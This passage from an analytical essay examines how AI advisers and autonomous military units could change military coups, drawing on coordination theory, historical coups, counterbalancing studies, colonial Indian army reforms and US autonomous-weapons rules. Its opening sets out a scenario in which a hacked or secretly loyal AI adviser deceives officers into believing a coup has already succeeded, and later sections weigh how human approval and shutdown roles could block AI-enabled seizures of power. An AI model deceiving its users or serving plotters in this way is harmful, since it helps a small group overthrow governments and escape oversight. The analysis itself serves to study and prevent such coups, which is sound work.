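Plotters who control the AI that officers consult may not need AI units to change what those officers expect. In the Forethought scenario mentioned earlier, a hacked AI adviser tells the whole military that a coup has already won. The country is in a crisis with a foreign adversary, and some senior officials, including the few officers cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools, think the civilian government will ruin national security. Most members of the military use the same AI adviser because it is the best of several available. After the plotters hack it, they take the main government buildings and meet no serious opposition from within the military. The same thing could happen without hacking if the adviser had been secretly loyal to the plotters from the start.

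A false report can have the same effect as a real AI bloc. In the worked example with no AI units, an officer puts the coup's chances at 40%. If the adviser convinces him that 20% of the army has already joined, his estimate rises to 50%, the same as if an AI bloc of that size had joined. If he is convinced that a third has joined, it rises to 60%. Once enough officers act on the report, it becomes true, as happens whenever "making a fact" succeeds.

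An AI adviser could be more persuasive than a captured radio station. Listeners know that plotters on the radio have a reason to lie, whereas an officer may have relied on his adviser for years and found it accurate. He can also question it, and it could tailor its answers to his doubts. If he phones ten colleagues to check, all ten may confirm the story because they have asked the same system, so their agreement would not be independent evidence.

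Unlike radio, the adviser speaks to each officer separately, so an officer who believes the message might still wonder whether others have received it. But if he knows that nearly everyone uses the same system, he can guess that they have.

Even an honest AI adviser could make coups harder to predict. Global games have a single outcome because each player has a slightly different estimate of the government's strength. If the adviser gave every officer the same estimate, and each knew that the others had it too, those differences would largely disappear. In theory, everyone joining and everyone staying out would then both be stable again. Laboratory evidence suggests this might matter less in practice. When Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels gave participants the same information, the participants still settled on consistent cutoffs, though these shifted toward the outcome that paid the group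 most.

Forethought recommends buying from several providers, but that may not be enough for advisers. The military in Forethought's own scenario has several, and most officers still use the same one. Ukraine's defense ministry wants a single advisory system, which would have obvious benefits in a war with Russia but would also give every commander the same source. An army could reduce the danger by keeping a way for commanders to reach one another without going through the adviser, such as a separate radio network, and having them practice using it.

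### Ideology and authority

The main objection to the coordination theory is that officers are not just trying to guess the winner. Orbach, a historian of coups in Germany and Japan, accepts much of the theory but argues that ideology and civilian authority can decide a coup. His two main cases are the Japanese mutiny of February 1936 and the plot to kill Hitler in July 1944.

In the Japanese case, a group of junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, killed several political and military leaders and occupied much of the area. The army's leadership was divided, and in the first few hours the rebels' sympathizers were in the stronger position. Some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put the mutiny down, and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if his generals did not act. The rebels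 regarded the emperor's authority as divine, and had only wanted to replace his advisers. No important officer could support them after that. Their soldiers deserted over the following days, and the mutiny ended without a major battle.

German plotters tried to kill Hitler with a bomb on July 20, 1944, and told other officers that the whole army had joined them. This claim influenced many officers while they were unsure whether Hitler was alive. The plotters failed to take the radio stations, and late that afternoon Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on the radio that Hitler had survived. Even some of the plotters' supporters then deserted them. According to Orbach, both sides had assumed from the beginning that soldiers loyal to Hitler would not follow their generals against him while he lived.

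A defender of the coordination theory could reply that in both cases ideology mattered because it shaped what people expected others to do. The German plotters needed Hitler dead because they expected ordinary soldiers to refuse their orders while he was alive, and officers changed sides as reports changed about whether he had survived. In Japan, waverers had been drifting toward the rebels until the emperor issued his order. Because everybody obeyed him, every general then knew what the others would do.

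The reply that ideology works by changing expectations is convincing for many of the German officers, who wavered as the news changed, but less so for Japan. The emperor's order could coordinate the generals only because they already accepted his authority. The same words from a finance minister would have done little. The order also seems to have changed what the rebels themselves wanted to do. If every effect of ideology counts as an effect on expectations, the theory becomes almost impossible to disprove. Officers who expected a coup to win and still refused to join would be evidence against it.

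Suppose that, in the worked example, such officers make up a third of the human force, and everyone knows they would never join. An undecided officer now thinks any share of the human force from zero to two thirds is equally likely to join. With a threshold of 0.6, an AI bloc must make up 0.4 of the total force, rather than 0.2, before he gives the coup even odds. A reputation for loyalty in part of the army therefore makes the rest harder to win over, even if the loyal units only stay out.

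Authority would have less effect on the AI units. The Japanese rebels lost their soldiers once the emperor's wishes were clear, but AI units built to obey a plotter would keep obeying him despite an emperor's order. The order would still influence the human officers, but they would have to stop a force that kept fighting. Plotters might also use AI to imitate a leader's voice. In 1944 a broadcast settled whether Hitler was alive, but officers who knew that anyone could fake one might stay uncertain longer.

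AI units might also make officers more willing to resist. Sutton points out that Singh's theory assumes officers on both sides care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own beliefs. An officer who would never attack another brigade might attack an AI unit, because destroying a robot isn't as morally serious as firing on comrades. But the robots could still kill his soldiers, and if other human units had joined the coup, he would still have to fight comrades.

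## What do past armies made of unlike parts show?

Officers in past coups often had to guess what a very different kind of unit would do. Rulers have created guards and militarized police to watch their armies, and armies have put tanks alongside infantry. France fought in Algeria with professional paratroopers and conscripts, and Britain held India with an army made up mostly of Indians. The history of these forces shows when soldiers who rejected a coup could stop it by refusing to take part and when they had to fight.

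### Forces that check the army

Counterbalancing means setting up armed forces outside the regular military's command so that they can check it. The political scientist Erica De Bruin explains in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that these forces, such as presidential guards and militarized police, answer to the ruler or a civilian ministry and can reach the places that plotters have to seize. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), she combined data on many countries' security forces with sixteen case studies and found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced.

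Separate forces might make a coup harder to organize, because their commanders rarely meet and cannot quietly agree on a plan. Some of their soldiers might also have a reason to resist the plotters. For example, a guard that owes its position to the president can expect a new government to demote or disband it. The case studies of twelve failed coups and four successful ones pointed mainly to resistance, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's later book.

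AI units have no positions to lose. If a government set up an AI force to check its army, only the people who controlled that force would have the motive that made past guards fight. The units themselves would resist a coup only if they were ordered or designed to. The human units in a mixed force might have a very strong motive to protect their positions, because their officers could foresee that a plotter who took power with AI units would have little need for infantry officers afterwards.

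Counterbalancing does not seem to discourage coup attempts. De Bruin found no fewer attempts against rulers who used it, and higher odds of an attempt in the year after a ruler created a new force. The Strategy Bridge reports that the risk rose after rulers created militias or intelligence services, but not clearly after they created presidential guards or militarized police. Soldiers may resent a rival force, or rulers may create new forces when they already expect a coup, and De Bruin acknowledges that her data cannot rule out the second explanation. An AI force would also be a new rival, and soldiers might resent it more because it could take their jobs as well as their budget.

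Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, a dissertation covering 151 countries from the early 1960s to 2008, gives a sense of the size of these effects. It first estimates whether a coup attempt occurs and then, allowing for that, whether it succeeds. Most of the figures compare a country near the bottom of the range (the 20th percentile) with one near the top (the 80th):

| What increases | Chance of an attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
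|---|---|---|
| **Paramilitaries' share of all armed personnel** | No clear change | Falls by 31% |
| **Combined measure of the number and size of paramilitary forces** | No clear change | Falls by 47% |
| **Number of separate forces able to fight on land** | No clear change | Falls by 72% |
| **Armored vehicles per soldier** | Falls by 31% | No clear change |

Powell's dissertation agrees with De Bruin that counterbalancing affects whether coups succeed, but not whether they happen. However, his journal article from the same year, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, used data from 1961 to 2000 and concluded that counterbalancing deters attempts. According to Jin's *Coup-proofing*, the article found that paramilitary forces reduced both attempts and success, while the number of separate ground forces affected neither. Results from similar data can therefore differ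 depending on the years and the measure used.

Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, disagree with De Bruin more directly. They found that between 1975 and 1999, coup attempts became less likely as rulers divided the military into about two equally strong organizations, and more likely again as they divided it further. They expected the same U-shaped pattern in whether coups succeed, but did not find it.

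Taken literally, this would mean an army split evenly between AI and human units would face the fewest coup attempts. But in the earlier model, an AI bloc with half the force could take power alone if the coup threshold was one half. The two results conflict because Böhmelt and Pilster studied organizations made up of people. A general who wanted to use one organization against another first had to win over its officers, while someone who controls an AI bloc doesn't need to win over any officers to use it.

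Researchers disagree about which events were coups. Albrecht and colleagues compared lists for 1950 to 2017 that contain between 409 and 530 attempts. The success rate is 51% on De Bruin's list and 40% on the longest list. Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, wanted to see how far her result on coup success depends on how counterbalancing is measured. That result is the best supported of these findings, since Powell reached it in a dissertation using three other measures, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

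The findings also provide little evidence about some of the people who might direct AI units. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) explains that her book, which draws on fifty years of data from 110 countries, is about traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. The book leaves out self-coups, so it cannot show whether a counterweight would stop a president who used AI units to close the legislature. A counterweight that answers directly to the president might well help him do it.

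Even a traditional counterweight divides an army, which makes it less effective in battle. The Strategy Bridge reports that an armed counterweight also makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that led to civil war. The risk of civil war is hard to avoid if counterweights work by giving soldiers a reason to fight.

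A guard can also stage a coup. Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago, in *Naval Forces and Civil-Military Relations*, describe how the presidential guard in Burkina Faso seized power in September 2015. Protests broke out, and four days later the leaders of the regular army announced that their troops were marching on the capital to restore the president. The coup failed. The guard was well placed to seize the government, but the rest of the army could still stop the coup by resisting. An AI force stationed around a palace would have the same advantage. Whether the army could still reverse a coup by the AI force after four days would depend on how strong that force was and whether it could hold the capital after seizing it.

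### More armored vehicles, fewer coups

The closest historical evidence on replacing soldiers with machines comes from tanks. In *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022) counted each country's armored vehicles per 100 ground soldiers from 1979 to 2019 and examined whether countries with a higher ratio had fewer coup attempts. Attempts were rare, with at least one in 155 of the 6,153 country-years in the data, or 2.5%.

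Armies with more armored vehicles per soldier had fewer coup attempts. A country with no armored vehicles had an estimated 3.5% chance of an attempt in a given year. With about three vehicles per 100 soldiers, a level that only a quarter of the observations exceeded, the chance was 1.8%. At the highest levels it was about 0.6%. Rich democracies can afford more tanks and have fewer coups anyway, so the estimates adjust for income, population, type of government, military spending and recent conflict. The pattern held in many further checks, including one that allowed for coup risk influencing how many vehicles a country had.

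This is surprising if coups are like battles, because tanks should then make plotters stronger and coups more common. If coups are more like elections, tanks might reduce them by keeping officers happy. The political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to give their militaries "toys" for this reason. Choulis and colleagues favor an explanation based on coordination, in which officers are deterred by the fear that a coup will lead units to fight one another. The more armor those units have, the more destructive the fighting would be. During a coup attempt in Kabul in 1990, for example, a rebel tank brigade fought armored police in the city.

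Armor also makes a coup harder to carry out quickly. Tank units are usually based outside the capital, so they have to drive in on roads where people can see and block them, and they maneuver badly in crowded streets. In Ghana in 1966, plotters sent infantry against the president's residence to avoid detection. The Tokyo mutiny of 1936 also relied on infantry, and two hours after it began the government still did not know what was happening. Senior officers also tend to know how many tanks each unit has, which makes it harder for plotters to exaggerate their strength.

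The link between vehicles and fewer coup attempts is better established than the explanation for it. Choulis and colleagues argue that officers' satisfaction cannot fully explain the pattern, because it holds among armies with the same military spending. But if officers prefer tanks to other things the budget could buy, they might still be more satisfied in an army that spent more of the same budget on tanks. There were also no data on which units held the vehicles, though fear of fighting between units should matter most where rival units all have armor, and much less where one loyal division has nearly all of it.

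The effect is also too small to help much in forecasting. Choulis and colleagues tested their model on held-back data, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Including armored vehicles raised the average score from 0.817 to 0.822, and in three of ten trials the model did better without them. Powell's figure of a 31% reduction is not fully independent support, because it comes from an earlier version of the same vehicle data.

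Once a coup had begun, the number of vehicles per soldier made no clear difference to whether it succeeded. Tanks helped plotters in some cases. In Greece in 1967, plotters used them to occupy the ministries without bloodshed because nobody else had the means to oppose them, and in Chile in 1973, plotters used them to shell the presidential palace. In other cases, tanks led to standoffs, and the plotters gave up.

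### The same vehicles without crews

If armor deters coups because officers fear a bloody fight between units, vehicles without crews should deter them less. In the earlier game between unit A, which favors a coup, and unit B, which prefers the government, each unit got 0 if they took opposite sides. Changing that number changes how costly a clash is:

| What each unit gets from a clash | How sure A must be that B will follow before it starts a coup | How sure B must be that A will join before it joins too |
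|---|---|---|
| **−5 (heavy losses)** | 88% | 53% |
| **0 (the earlier example)** | 67% | 60% |
| **1 (mostly machines lost)** | 50% | 67% |

The middle column assumes that A gets 2 if it stays loyal and 3 if it starts a coup and B follows. If a clash gives A 0, starting the coup is the better choice only when B is more than two thirds likely to follow. The heavy losses in the first row raise this threshold to 88%, which is the effect Choulis and colleagues describe. Clashes with lighter losses lower it to 50%, so plotters need less confidence before they act. B is also less willing to give in, so the likely result is more coup attempts and more fighting.

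The losses from fighting may fall for only one side. If A is an AI unit and B is a human one, A's controller risks machines while B's officers still risk their soldiers. The controller would then start a coup at 50%, but B's officers would be no more willing to resist than before, unless they found it easier to fire on robots than on comrades. This is the worst combination for a government, and a mixed force would make it possible.

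Even without crews, fighting would kill civilians and destroy expensive equipment that the country might need against a foreign enemy. A tank without a crew is as easy to see on a road as any other tank, although small drones are easier to hide. But officers would find it harder to judge their rivals' strength if they did not know who controlled the AI units.

Unarmed people can stop a tank only if its driver is unwilling to run them over. Designers could make an AI vehicle stop for people too, but a plotter who controlled its software might be able to disable this safeguard.

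Navies are another sign that crews matter. Böhmelt and colleagues found that from 1970 to 2007, countries with larger navies relative to their armies were more likely to have coup attempts, even though warships are of little use for occupying ministries. They suggest that naval officers have closer ties to the urban middle class, which is well placed to support a coup. The Ottoman sultan Abdul Hamid II kept his fleet in dock partly because many officers from his military colleges had liberal views and he feared they would turn the ships' guns on his palace. An AI-operated ship would have no crew with such ties, so whoever controlled it would determine which side it took.

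Choulis and colleagues' result is therefore poor evidence that AI units would make coups rarer. It comes from armies with a few vehicles per 100 soldiers, and all of those vehicles needed crews. An AI unit may have vehicles and no soldiers, and the data include nothing like that. Heavy, visible AI units divided between rival commanders might still deter a coup, because a fight between them would be very destructive. If one person controlled them all, he would have no rival armor to fear.

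### Three coups that failed

Three failed coups show in more detail how people in very different parts of the state's forces can stop a plot:

| Coup | Who refused | What they controlled | Whether they resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Algiers, 1961** | Conscripts, aircrews and some commanders | Most of the manpower, many transport aircraft and much of the daily running of the army | Some did, mainly by sabotage and by detaining officers |
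| **Moscow, 1991** | Commandos and some senior commanders | The ability to storm the parliament | Most did not, though a few tank crews changed sides |
| **Turkey, 2016** | Most of the military and the police | Most ground forces and the police special units | Many did, in open fighting |

In April 1961 four retired French generals, led by Maurice Challe, tried to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. A parachute regiment of the Foreign Legion seized Algiers overnight. The generals had some of the best professional units in the French army, but most of the several hundred thousand French troops in Algeria were conscripts, and few of them wanted to prolong the war. On April 23 de Gaulle appeared on television in uniform and forbade soldiers to obey the generals. Many conscripts heard him on their transistor radios. Over the next two days some refused to leave their barracks,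 and others disrupted communications or locked up their officers. Aircrews flew transport planes back to France, which made it harder for the generals to drop paratroopers on Paris. Challe surrendered within five days.

The Algiers coup supports the idea that human units can veto a coup, mainly by refusing to work. The professionals could seize a city, but they could not run an army of conscripts or continue the war in Algeria without the conscripts' cooperation. But the conscripts may get too much of the credit. Several senior commanders had refused to join or were waiting to see who would win, and de Gaulle told both them and the conscripts in his broadcast that the government intended to fight. It is hard to say whether the coup would have failed if the conscripts had obeyed and the commanders had still hesitated.

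How this case compares with a mixed force depends on which units AI replaces. If AI units had replaced the paratroopers, the conscripts could still have refused to supply them, but if AI units under Challe's control had replaced the conscripts, de Gaulle's broadcast would have had almost nobody to persuade. In Ukraine, robots have so far taken over much more supply work than fighting, so even before machines can storm a city, soldiers could lose the ability to block a coup by withholding supplies.

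In August 1991, coup plotters including the Soviet defense minister and the head of the KGB detained President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea and sent armored columns into Moscow. According to Choulis and colleagues, the columns took up positions to attack the parliament and other government offices but found civilians putting up barricades. Three civilians died in a clash with armored vehicles. By most accounts, members of Alpha, the KGB commando unit assigned to lead the assault on the parliament, told their commanders that they would not do it. After the coup failed, they had reason to claim they had refused, but the assault did not take place, and on August 21 the defense minister ordered his troops out of the city.

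This was also a veto by refusal, but a much smaller group held it. The plotters had thousands of soldiers in Moscow, yet Alpha, a unit of a few hundred commandos, could make an attack on the parliament much harder by staying out. Alpha mattered because of its training and the job the plotters needed it to do, so a count of soldiers or tanks would not have shown its importance. An AI unit able to clear a defended building would have given the plotters an alternative to Alpha.

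Choulis and colleagues think the plotters gave up because a bloody fight was becoming more likely. AI units that obeyed orders to fire would have made little difference if the plotters themselves were unwilling to kill a large crowd, but they might have saved the coup if the plotters were willing and doubted only that their soldiers would obey. The evidence fits both explanations, since leaders who expect their troops to refuse also have a good reason to decide against bloodshed. In either case, people planning a coup with AI units could not leave the decision to kill to their soldiers.

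The plotters of Turkey's July 2016 coup attempt were willing to kill. Their warplanes bombed the parliament and a police special forces headquarters, and about 250 people died, not counting the plotters. The Turkish general staff later said that 8,651 soldiers, about 1.5% of the military, had taken part, with 35 aircraft and 74 tanks. The commander of the Istanbul-based First Army publicly opposed the coup that night, and police units fought the rebels. Choulis and colleagues note that civilians blocked base gates, which kept many tanks from getting out. The sight of armored vehicles in Istanbul had warned the government's supporters early.

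This was a veto through resistance, because a small force with tanks and aircraft might have succeeded if most of the military had only stood aside. By the earlier arithmetic, if all units are equally strong, about 1.5% of the rest of an army is enough to match a rebel force of 1.5%. The rebels' weapons made them stronger than most forces of their size, but the resistance extended far beyond that 1.5%. The role of the police, who answered to the interior ministry, also fits De Bruin's finding that forces outside the army's command make coups fail by fighting them.

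Many of the soldiers used in Turkey's 2016 coup attempt gave up during the night and the following morning. Some said their commanders had told them they were on an exercise, and soldiers who had closed a bridge over the Bosphorus surrendered with their tanks. AI vehicles would not have surrendered when a crowd surrounded them or when they learned that the coup was failing, unless their design allowed it. Plotters might also be able to mislead AI units about the purpose of an operation for longer, since the units could find out by looking around and talking to people on the bridge only if they had the ability and freedom to do so. With AI units, the plotters would still have been a small minority, but the government's supporters would have had to destroy or disable those units to stop them.

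None of the three cases is an example of bypass, but all three coups failed, so they were more likely to show people using a veto. Greece in 1967 comes closer to a bypass, because the rest of the country had no means of opposing the army's tanks. The plotters still depended on the tank crews, and any AI force that could do the same without crews would have one fewer way to fail.

### The Indian army after 1857

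Britain's reorganization of its Indian army was an early attempt to set by rule what share of a mixed force should be troops the government trusted. It followed a rebellion that began in May 1857, when Indian soldiers of the East India Company's Bengal Army mutinied at Meerut and marched to Delhi. The rebellion grew into a war against foreign rule, so it was not a coup in Singh's sense. But as in a coup, the government faced the question of which units would turn against it and which would fight for it.

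At the time there were about five Indian soldiers for every British one. The Bengal Army had recruited many of its infantry from high-caste families in the same few regions, and they shared grievances, including a rumor that new rifle cartridges contained cow and pig fat. Most of its infantry regiments mutinied or were disarmed by British officers who feared they would. Like AI units that share a model, these regiments had so much in common that one cause could turn many of them at once. The separate armies of Madras and Bombay, which recruited differently, mostly stayed loyal.

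Sikh, Punjabi and Gurkha soldiers made up a large part of the force that retook Delhi for the British in September 1857. Of all the groups in these cases, they came closest to being a swing faction, which was possible because the rest of the army had split. Britain had too few of its own troops in northern India to put down the rebellion quickly without them, and the rebels would have been much stronger with their support.

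In 1859 a royal commission recommended one British soldier for every two Indian soldiers in Bengal, and one for every three in Madras and Bombay. The British also took over nearly all the artillery, leaving Indian gunners only a few light mountain batteries. Controlling the guns made British troops stronger than their numbers alone would have. For example, if it made each British soldier as effective as two Indian soldiers, the British third of the troops in Bengal would have had half of the total fighting strength.

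Britain also tried to make it harder for the Indian regiments to act together by recruiting from different communities and often keeping them in separate companies or regiments. Charles Wood, the British minister responsible for India, wrote in 1862 that if one regiment mutinied, he wanted the next to be so foreign to it that it would be ready to fire on it. Counterbalancing in De Bruin's cases depended on the same willingness to resist other units.

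The new arrangement gave British troops a veto through resistance. A government that copied it for a mixed force would guarantee human units a fixed share of the army, reserve the most important weapons for them, and buy its AI units from suppliers different enough that one bloc would oppose another. This would protect the government better than the fixed share alone, because a third of the army, armed only with ordinary weapons, could not have matched a united majority.

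The comparison is weakest on loyalty. In 1857, British officials could be fairly sure that British regiments would not join an Indian rebellion, but human brigades in a mixed force might include the plotters or their friends. Mutiny also took weeks to spread in 1857, which gave officers time to disarm regiments they suspected. A plotter who controlled the software of several AI units could turn them all against the government at once. And AI units from different suppliers would have no reason to distrust one another, so the government would have to order or design them to fight one another.

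Reserving weapons for people would also weaken an army more than reserving them for British troops did in India. British gunners could fire a cannon as well as Indian gunners could, so the army lost little by excluding Indians. A government that buys AI units because they use certain weapons better than people do would lose that advantage if it reserved those weapons for people. Britain gave up its rules when it needed more soldiers. It began forming Indian field artillery units in the 1930s, and during the Second World War the Indian Army grew from about 200,000 to more than two million, far too many for British troops to remain a third of the force.

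## Which human jobs give a real veto?

Britain reserved the artillery for British soldiers so that a minority of its Indian army could defeat a mutiny by the majority. A government with a mixed force could reserve certain jobs, rather than weapons, for people. If AI units cannot act until a certain officer agrees, or cannot keep operating without a certain crew, those people can block a coup however small their share of the force. Many jobs seem to give people such a veto but don't, usually because the plotters could finish the coup before anyone's absence mattered, or could quickly find someone else to do the job.

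### Approval, stopping and dependence

People can have three kinds of hold over an AI unit:

- **Approval.** Nothing happens until the person agrees.
- **Power to stop.** The action goes ahead by itself, but the person can halt it.
- **Dependence.** The unit needs the person's work, such as refueling, repairs or running its communications.

A human job gives a real veto over a coup if the operation would fail when the person does nothing, and would fail before the plotters could replace or overrule that person.

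An officer whose approval is necessary can block an operation immediately by doing nothing, even if he is only asleep or undecided. But giving approval takes only a moment, so his veto is worthless if the plotters can turn to someone else with the same authority.

Someone with only the power to stop an operation cannot block it by doing nothing. He has to notice what is happening, recognize it as a coup and act while he can still reach the machines. Like an officer who must resist a coup, he may hesitate for fear of ending up alone on the losing side. However, one person with a shutdown control may be enough to stop a coup, whereas armed resistance usually takes many.

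Whether the people who support AI units can veto a coup depends on how soon the units would stop without them and how quickly the plotters could replace them. Suppose a coup needs its AI units to work for 48 hours, their batteries last 6 hours, and only a specialist crew can recharge them. If the plotters would need three days to find another crew, the crew can end the coup by staying at home. If they could find one in 4 hours, the units would never stop. If the units carry enough ammunition for ten days, the people who supply ammunition have no veto over the seizure of power, though they might still bring down the new government later.

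The table applies the test to an army whose AI units could take the capital by themselves. No army has such units, so the entries are estimates.

| Post | Kind of hold | If the person does nothing | Could plotters replace or overrule the person in time? | Real veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approving each attack** | Approval | No attack begins | Within minutes, if many officers have the same authority | Yes, if few others can approve |
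| **Approving missions in advance** | Approval | New missions wait, but approved ones go ahead | Depends on who else can approve | Only over new missions |
| **Supervising with a shutdown control** | Power to stop | The operation continues | They may not need to | Only if the supervisor acts in time |
| **Maintenance** | Dependence | Machines break down over days | Often | Rarely |
| **Fuel and batteries** | Dependence | Small machines stop within hours | Sometimes | Yes, if the work needs rare skills |
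| **Network control** | Power to stop and dependence | The network may run for days | Probably | Mainly by acting |
| **Command of the capital garrison** | Power to stop | AI units take the capital | They may not need to | Only by resisting |

The garrison commander has traditionally been one of the most important people for plotters to win over, but his refusal is a veto only if they still need his infantry, for example to control crowds.

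A designer can also change the kind of hold a job gives someone over the AI units. If a network controller merely keeps the equipment running, the units might operate for days without him. If they stop unless he and his colleagues renew their permission every 12 hours, he can veto an operation within that time by doing nothing. An enemy who killed the controllers or jammed their signals could then disable the army, so a government at war would probably want a longer interval than one that mainly feared a coup.

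### The American rules

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them, and its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not mean that a person must approve each attack. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders and operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war. Designers must give trained operators clear ways to turn the weapons on and off. The directive therefore guarantees operators the power to stop a weapon more clearly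 than it guarantees human approval of each attack.

Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, according to MilitarySpot's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Some weapons are exempt, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. It is also hard to tell how much the review constrains anyone. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet required the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the department had still disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

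Even a strict review would give the reviewers a veto over types of weapon, not over their use. They could refuse to field a robot that obeyed one person, which would be valuable. But once the army had thousands of approved robots, a plotter could use them without the reviewers' approval.

These rules may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, but there was no public sign of a new version by early December. The memorandum also requires a yearly review, the directive's first fixed review schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

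Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The difference matters in a coup because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon chooses its targets and can prevent an attack by doing nothing, while an operator who only supervises has to intervene to stop one.

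The directive has a more basic weakness as protection against a coup, because the person it makes responsible for each use of force could be the plotter. It is also a Pentagon policy rather than a law, so a defense secretary who supported a coup could change it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that NSPM-11 makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. That leaves few people outside the chain of command with power over AI units.

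### What the United States and China said

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

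China's official account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions. According to Voice of America, no written statement after the talks recorded the agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

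Xi had reached a firmer agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A White House statement and an official Chinese summary both included this point, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

Either country would struggle to check whether the other was keeping such a promise. Fujimoto and Benz describe how Cold War inspectors dealt with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned by treaty. The inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Inspectors have no comparable measurement for AI. They could watch an officer press a button and still not know whether the system would have acted without it.

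Even a binding, verifiable version of the agreement would do little to prevent coups, because a president who ordered AI units to close the legislature would himself meet the requirement for human involvement. To protect a government, a rule has to require the consent of someone other than the person giving the order.

### Is approval more than a formality?

A second person's approval is useful only if they would sometimes refuse. Psychologists have found that people often accept a machine's advice even when they have the information to see that it is wrong.

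In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to point out, compared with 97% for students without it. When the gauges showed that the aid's recommendation was wrong, students still followed it about two thirds of the time.

In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues reported an experiment with a more military setting. Several hundred participants looked at images in a simulated drone mission, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was actually random. When it disagreed with them, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

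How people respond to AI advice also depends on what they know about AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI system. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. A brief introduction to AI might therefore make approving officers more deferential to it than officers with no training.

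Soldiers have made similar mistakes. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defense system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The soldiers operating it fired, killing both airmen. They could have withheld fire, but they had very little time and believed they were under attack.

These results are most relevant to the ordinary-looking orders that a plotter might give first, since an officer might approve a dozen of these without realizing what they were for. The results do not show that he would approve an attack on his own parliament because a screen recommended it. Participants in the experiments watched ambiguous images or gauges and had no political reason to refuse.

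The number of decisions matters too. American targeting software can process 5,000 targets a day. If one officer at a time, around the clock, had to approve every target, each would get about 17 seconds. With officers working ten at a time, each target would get almost three minutes, which might be enough to reject an obvious mistake but not to investigate a claim that loyal troops had joined a coup.

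People cannot closely follow systems that act very fast, run in large numbers, or do almost nothing for weeks. One response is to have people make decisions in advance, at a calmer time. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) proposes "advance control directives", modeled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Responsible officers would study the systems in simulations, slowed down or sped up as needed, and then approve a set of future actions with limits.

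Approving a mission in advance could make approval more thoughtful, but the officer could not veto later decisions made under that approval. An officer who had approved "defending government buildings against armed attackers" would have no say when a plotter decided who the attackers were. The approval would be safer if it covered only a particular area outside the country and expired on a fixed date. Sending AI units into the capital would then need new approval.

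### Smaller command staffs

Generals rarely issue detailed orders alone. Staff officers collect intelligence, write the plans and pass the orders on, so a general planning a coup has to involve some of them, hide his purpose from them or do without them. AI could reduce the number of staff officers he needs.

American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* describes research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies on staffs that use AI agents, software that can pursue goals on its own initiative. The team designed several kinds of staff and tested them in three scenarios of a war between major powers: a blockade, a campaign of missile strikes and an island invasion. One design, which the team tested with several AI models, did better than the others in every scenario. It kept people in a continuous exchange with the agents, which produced options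 for the commander to choose from and refine.

The research leader, an Army reserve officer, expects such staffs to be smaller and therefore harder for an enemy to find and destroy. He also warns that without training, many users rely on the AI instead of thinking for themselves. The tests measured how well the staffs planned, so they are weak evidence on whether people would catch an unlawful order. But if an AI-assisted staff of ten replaced a staff of a hundred, ninety fewer people would see the general's plans and have a chance to object or warn someone.

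### Approval by several officers

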